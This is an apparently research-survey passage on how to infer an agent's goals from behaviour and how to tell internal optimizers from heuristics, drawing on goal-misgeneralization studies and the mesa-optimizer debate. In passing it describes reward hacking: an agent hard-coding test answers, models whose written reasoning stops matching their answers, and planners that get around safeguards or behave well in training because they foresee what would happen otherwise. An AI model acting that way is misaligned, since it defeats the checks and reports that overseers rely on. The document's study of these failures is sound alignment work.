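Most real agents make mistakes, so inferring what they want also requires knowing how they err. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and play well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Suppose that the shortest complete description of an agent's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. The explanation that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does takes those 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 more to specify "reward this behaviour, and maximize the reward". The explanation that the agent hates everything it does and always picks the worst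 option takes about the same number. The sensible explanation, with ordinary desires and ordinary weaknesses, also has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than 1,000 bits. It is therefore at most a few bits shorter than the two absurd explanations, and it may well be longer.

Separating goals from flaws therefore requires further assumptions, such as that people usually want what they say they want. Looking inside a system provides more evidence, but somebody still has to decide which parts count as the goal. For example, researchers have traced how the Sokoban network chooses between routes, but its goal remains open to interpretation.

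Doing well by some measure doesn't show that an agent is pursuing that measure. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) mentions agents designed only to explore as wide a range of states and actions as they can. These agents can perform as well as reward-maximizing agents, though their behaviour is much more varied.

Theorems have long been used to assign goals and beliefs to agents. In the 1950s Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximizing expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that even a purely random policy may fit this description, although choosing at random takes no knowledge of the world. Savage's theorem is a precise form of as-if optimization and doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the choices.

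### Measuring goal-directedness without a mechanism

Some researchers accept this limit and measure only how well goals explain behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares describing a system as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with describing it as an *agent*, which optimizes a function. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability that the system is an agent, given its observed behaviour.

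Suppose an object makes ten moves across a grid, straight to one corner. If we describe it as an agent that has 16 equally likely destinations and always takes the direct route, the probability of this path is 1/16. If we describe it as a device that moves in either of two directions with equal probability at each step, the probability is 1/1,024. If we thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand, the agent description now has a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. But if we describe the object as a device with the built-in rule "move towards that corner", the probability of the path is 1. Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative, and our conclusion here depends on which devices we consider and how likely we thought each one was beforehand.

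The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, uses pure chance as its baseline instead. Suppose a prize is always behind one of two doors and an agent picks the right door 90% of the time. If we predict its choices by treating the doors as equally likely, our average error is 1 bit per choice. If we assume the agent wants the prize but sometimes slips, we can assign 90% to the right door, which reduces the average error to 0.47 bits. The agent's score is the difference, 0.53 bits. An agent that always found the prize would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

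This measure gives Ng and Russell's constant reward a score of zero. An agent that gains nothing by choosing one door over another has no reason to favour either, so the constant reward predicts its behaviour no better than chance. The measure does not rule out the other trivial explanation, that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. That explanation would get the maximum score for any perfectly predictable behaviour, so whoever uses the measure has to restrict which goals they consider.

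Both methods use only behaviour, so they would give the cart's solver and its clipped rule the same score as long as the penalty on effort didn't change.

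## Which behavioural tests separate heuristics from internal optimization

Raising the penalty on effort distinguished the cart's two controllers, because the solver changed its correction and the clipped rule did not. A useful behavioural test changes something that an optimizer and a heuristic would probably respond to differently, and the larger that difference, the more we can learn.

Suppose we think beforehand that a system is equally likely to be an internal optimizer or to follow heuristics. An optimizer would pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and a heuristic with probability 0.6. If the system passes, the probability that it is an optimizer is

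0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If a heuristic would pass with a probability of only 0.1, the figure is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

The optimizer is equally likely to pass both tests, so the difference in evidence comes entirely from how hard they are for a heuristic. A system would have to pass six independent tests of the easier kind to give us as much evidence as one pass on the harder kind. Tests on familiar tasks are usually easy for a heuristic.

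Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study animals, by varying their surroundings and watching what they do. In one example, two agents' bug fixes pass every software test, but one agent has found the cause while the other has hard-coded the answers the tests expect. Cherep and colleagues want behavioural tests whose results differ whenever the property of interest differs. No behavioural test can fully meet that standard for internal search, because a heuristic can have exactly the same policy as an optimizer. Such a test can at most make a heuristic unlikely to pass.

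### Changing values and consequences

When an outcome loses its value, an optimizer should stop pursuing it once its criterion reflects the change, while a system following a heuristic should continue. Rats that pressed a lever less after learning to dislike the food it delivered passed this test. *E. coli* fails it because it eats glucose first even when a poor nitrogen source makes glucose one of the worst foods available.

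A system can also pass because it receives an input that signals the change. The longer cart rule adjusted to a new penalty this way, and a language model usually gets its goal from the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes, which it moved through one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

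The model adjusted in most runs, but some attraction to the key remained. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The adjustment is only weak evidence of optimization, because the model could see whether there was a door, and the rule "fetch the key if there is a door" would have been enough to produce the adjustment.

A system that relies on stored answers, including stored forecasts, has more trouble adapting when its actions start leading to different outcomes. People who had learned sequences of pictures adjusted less well when the sequences ended differently than when the rewards changed.

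A system that relies on feedback can also pass this test. For example, bacteria with an artificial gene switch adjusted when the switch's enzymes were swapped, without comparing anything. But a planner that has not discovered the change will fail the test.

### New situations, extra time and errors

An optimizer can work out what to do in a situation its training never covered, provided that its world model still applies. The Sokoban network succeeded with seven boxes after training on four, which is consistent with optimization. But after broad training, few situations are really new, and some heuristics also work well outside the conditions they were learned in. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their mazes, and swapped the start with the goal, without significantly affecting the model's performance. This is evidence that the model hadn't memorized particular layouts, but a model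 following the rule "step towards the goal unless a wall is in the way" would also be unaffected by these changes.

A simple mechanism can cope with changed conditions better than a complicated one. Cherep and colleagues describe a comparison between trained controllers for walking robots and simple oscillators that use no sensors. Both performed about equally well on the usual benchmarks, but when the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working. An optimizer can also fail in new conditions for reasons unrelated to its objective, as the Sokoban network did on large grids when its paths faded.

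Extra computation should help a system that has not finished searching but make no difference to a lookup table. It raised the Sokoban network's success rate by nearly five percentage points. However, a system might also improve by using the extra time to refine a single answer, as stacked attention layers do when they repeatedly correct one prediction. An optimizer that has already finished its search gains nothing from more time. Researchers can also reduce the computation available, for example by giving people a second task, which disrupts their planning until they have had enough practice.

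The pattern of errors is often more informative than their number. A heuristic's errors should follow the cue it relies on, as when starlings took more food after a single long trip. An optimizer's errors should come from a mistaken world model, a search that stops too early or the wrong criterion. Arghal and colleagues looked for errors caused by a mistaken world model. They trained a probe to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map of each maze from its internal activity, then checked the model's wrong moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of these moves would have been optimal if the map had been correct.

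The wrong moves that fitted the model's mistaken map may have been sensible choices based on false beliefs. But two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in open parts of a maze, so some wrong moves would fit a mistaken map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true maze slightly better than they fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because their method reduced the model's imprecise information about where things were to a single square.

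A poor optimizer is especially hard to recognize from its errors. If a chess network finds a winning sacrifice internally but plays a quiet move instead, its move looks the same as that of a network that did not find the sacrifice.

In the table, a dash marks a test that none of the experiments on that case included, although other researchers may have run it.

| Case | New objective | New consequences | New situation | Change in time or computation | Errors |
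|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial metabolism | – | After losing a gene, mostly stays near old fluxes | Grows slowly on glycerol until it evolves | – | – |
| Bacterial growth laws | Still eats glucose first | Adjusts to blocked lactose uptake | Makes too much protein when a drug blocks DNA synthesis | – | Follow a misleading signal |
| Single cells | – | Artificial switch adjusts | About 1 in 1,000 yeast cells adapts | Yeast improve over days | Confuse similar foods |
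| Foraging animals | – | Bees stay longer when flowers are farther apart | Some wasps repeat themselves, others adapt | – | Starlings follow the latest trip |
| Rats and people | Rats adjust after some kinds of training | People adjust partly | – | A second task disrupts people's planning | People show a mixture of strategies |
| Sokoban network | – | – | Copes with more boxes but not much larger grids | Extra steps help | Pushes a box too early |
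| Chess networks | – | – | Play a shuffled variant, but worse than search programs | – | Prefer safe moves to winning sacrifices |
| Language models | Mostly ignore a useless key | – | Unaffected by rotated mazes | – | Often fit a mistaken map |

The Sokoban and chess networks have dashes for the two tests that simple heuristics are least likely to pass, because these tests are hard to run fairly on such networks. If someone added a penalty for crossing certain squares, for example, the Sokoban network would have no way to detect the penalty, so it would behave as before even if it was searching. The best evidence that it searches comes from studying its internals.

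### Skilful pursuit of the wrong target

Some of the best-known behavioural tests of trained agents place them in situations where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to do this.

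Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys it had to collect first. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It therefore failed the kind of revaluation test that GPT-OSS-20B mostly passed.

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as low reward combined with behaviour that looks more like an agent's than a device's. They tested the definition in a small grid world using the method from *Agents and Devices*. The method assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that went to the goal's old position, compared with 6.7% for one that started from a new place and moved at random. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low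 reward" undefined. A bigger limitation for identifying the mechanism is that a stored rule for reaching the old position would produce the same path. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

One experiment makes it less likely that a single objective governs the CoinRun agent. The agent's network has two outputs, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. If the actor had been seeking the positions the critic rated highest, it should have stopped at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The rule "keep going right and avoid obstacles" explains this well. A search for ways to get as far right as possible would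 explain it equally well, but that search would need an objective separate from the critic's.

Later work on CoinRun also suggests a misapplied heuristic. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that their agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin. The agent therefore wasn't noticing the coin and choosing the end of the level instead. This doesn't rule out an optimizer, since an optimizer whose only goal was to reach the end would have no use for information about coins. The finding also makes the example an awkward fit for the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which requires a model to be capable of achieving the intended goal, because an agent that cannot detect coins arguably lacks that capability.

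Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents behave coherently when they have to choose between objects that never appeared together in training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, in most cases followed by a second object in a second stage of training. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The researchers gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another was

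1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

where the gap is the first object's score minus the second's. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest.

A heuristic can also produce such coherence, even though the coherence looks like evidence of an internal objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is attracted to crosses with a strength of 2 and to red objects with a strength of 1. A black cross then scores 2, a red ring 1 and a black ring 0. The agent will choose the cross over the red ring 73% of the time and over the black ring 88% of the time. Its preferences are consistent, although it does not predict the consequences of its choices.

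Brown and Young found other signs that training had built up responses to particular features. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and the agents still favoured features rewarded in the first stage of training after the second stage. If both goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they responded less to what was new about the second goal. Brown and Young could predict much of this from a model with a few variables that change during training. Even if the agents only follow heuristics, this lets researchers anticipate which wrong target an agent will pursue.

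Language models can learn a wrong target that clearly requires no search. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose answers by position, and their written reasoning stopped matching the answers they selected. A model may thus compare the options sensibly in writing and then choose by a rule that ignores the comparison.

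### What interventions can add

Because behaviour alone cannot rule out an elaborate heuristic, researchers also use causal interventions.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese helped predict its choice, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. Only the number of steps should affect a planner that looks for the shortest route to the cheese, so this result suggests that the agent responds to how close the cheese looks.

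The researchers then found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, they could often send the agent to a place with no cheese. This is much better evidence of an internal goal than behaviour alone, because the edit changed the agent's destination while the maze stayed the same. But the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect.

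An agent can represent a destination internally without being an internal optimizer, because a heuristic could use that representation to head towards the destination without comparing routes. To show that the agent searches, researchers would have to find the routes it considers and change how it chooses between them, as they did with the Sokoban network.

Without interventions, it is easy to mistake information inside a network for a plan. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a probe could predict the future positions of agents that had received extra training in estimating their own position, but it did no better than chance on agents without that training. The main experiments also did not test whether altering the position information would change where the agents went.

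An intervention can also fail even when the model uses the information being targeted. Arghal and colleagues could read a rough map from a single layer of GPT-OSS-20B, but replacing the activity in one layer did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once. The model may use the information somewhere other than where the probe finds it, or it may store copies elsewhere. Cherep and colleagues therefore recommend using behavioural tests to identify a pattern and studies of the network's internals to explain it.

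### Does the worry depend on search?

Some critics think that the concern about mesa-optimizers relies too heavily on internal search. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett objected that the definition from Hubinger and colleagues excludes humans, who are supposed to be the standard example, because most human optimization is implicit. Experiments suggest that people sometimes plan, so the objection goes too far if it means that they never search. But much of what people do, including much of the harm they do, plausibly involves no explicit comparison of alternatives.

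Barnett gave an artificial example in *Malign generalization without internal search*. A spacecraft learns to land on pads that are always red during training, although a pair of flags is the real marker of a pad. It follows three rules that set how hard to fire its two thrusters, depending on whether red ground is to its left, to its right, or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the craft will steer competently into the crater. It does not compare plans, and learning more about craters would not correct it, because it was right about where the red ground was.

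Barnett extended the argument to more capable systems by imagining an agent that uses a list of rules to choose among powerful subroutines. Some of these subroutines might perform searches, such as finding the fastest route to Paris. Even if every search worked as intended, the agent could still do harm if a rule called the wrong subroutine.

Hubinger replied that this agent is an optimizer whose objective depends on the rules. Simple examples such as the lander can go wrong without search, but Hubinger thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system would need optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett answered that we can always invent an objective to fit a system's behaviour, and may learn nothing from it about how the system works. In practice, a tool designed to find a network's objective would find none in the lander. Hubinger thought that a fixed list of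 rules would be fairly easy to interpret, and was more worried about objectives that change as a result of the system's own optimization.

The better reason to care about search is that it helps predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a high ridge stands between the spacecraft and the red crater. The three rules will steer the spacecraft into the ridge. A planner that has an accurate world model and aims to reach red ground will fly over it, even if training included no ridges. If the operators cover the crater with a grey sheet, the rules will no longer apply, but the planner may look for red ground elsewhere or try to remove the sheet. Both systems have learned the wrong target, but we should expect only the planner to find new ways of reaching it when someone obstructs it.

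*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a better world model can make such a planner more dangerous. If the planner evaluates outcomes wrongly, more accurate predictions will help it pursue the wrong ones. Developers who saw only that their model was becoming more capable might think it was also becoming safer.

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger expected training to favour search because search is fairly simple and generalizes well. But to predict what a searching system will do, we also need to know what it searches for and how reliable its world model is.

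How much search matters depends on the kind of harm. A system can competently pursue a wrong target in familiar surroundings with heuristics alone. Planning matters much more if the worry is that the system will find unfamiliar ways around safeguards, or behave well in training because it has worked out what would happen if it didn't. A heuristic might still imitate such behaviour if training had rewarded something similar.

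Some remedies do not require knowing whether an agent follows heuristics or optimizes internally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, with training that tries to minimize the largest expected regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points and sits at the end of the level in all but one of 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs to the end and misses the misplaced coin will average 9.99 points, so ordinary training may leave its behaviour unchanged. But its regret in the exceptional level is 10, so training to minimize the largest regret strongly favours a different policy. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralization than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum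 regret. These methods can correct a bad rule or a bad mesa-objective, but only if the training levels include a situation that exposes it.
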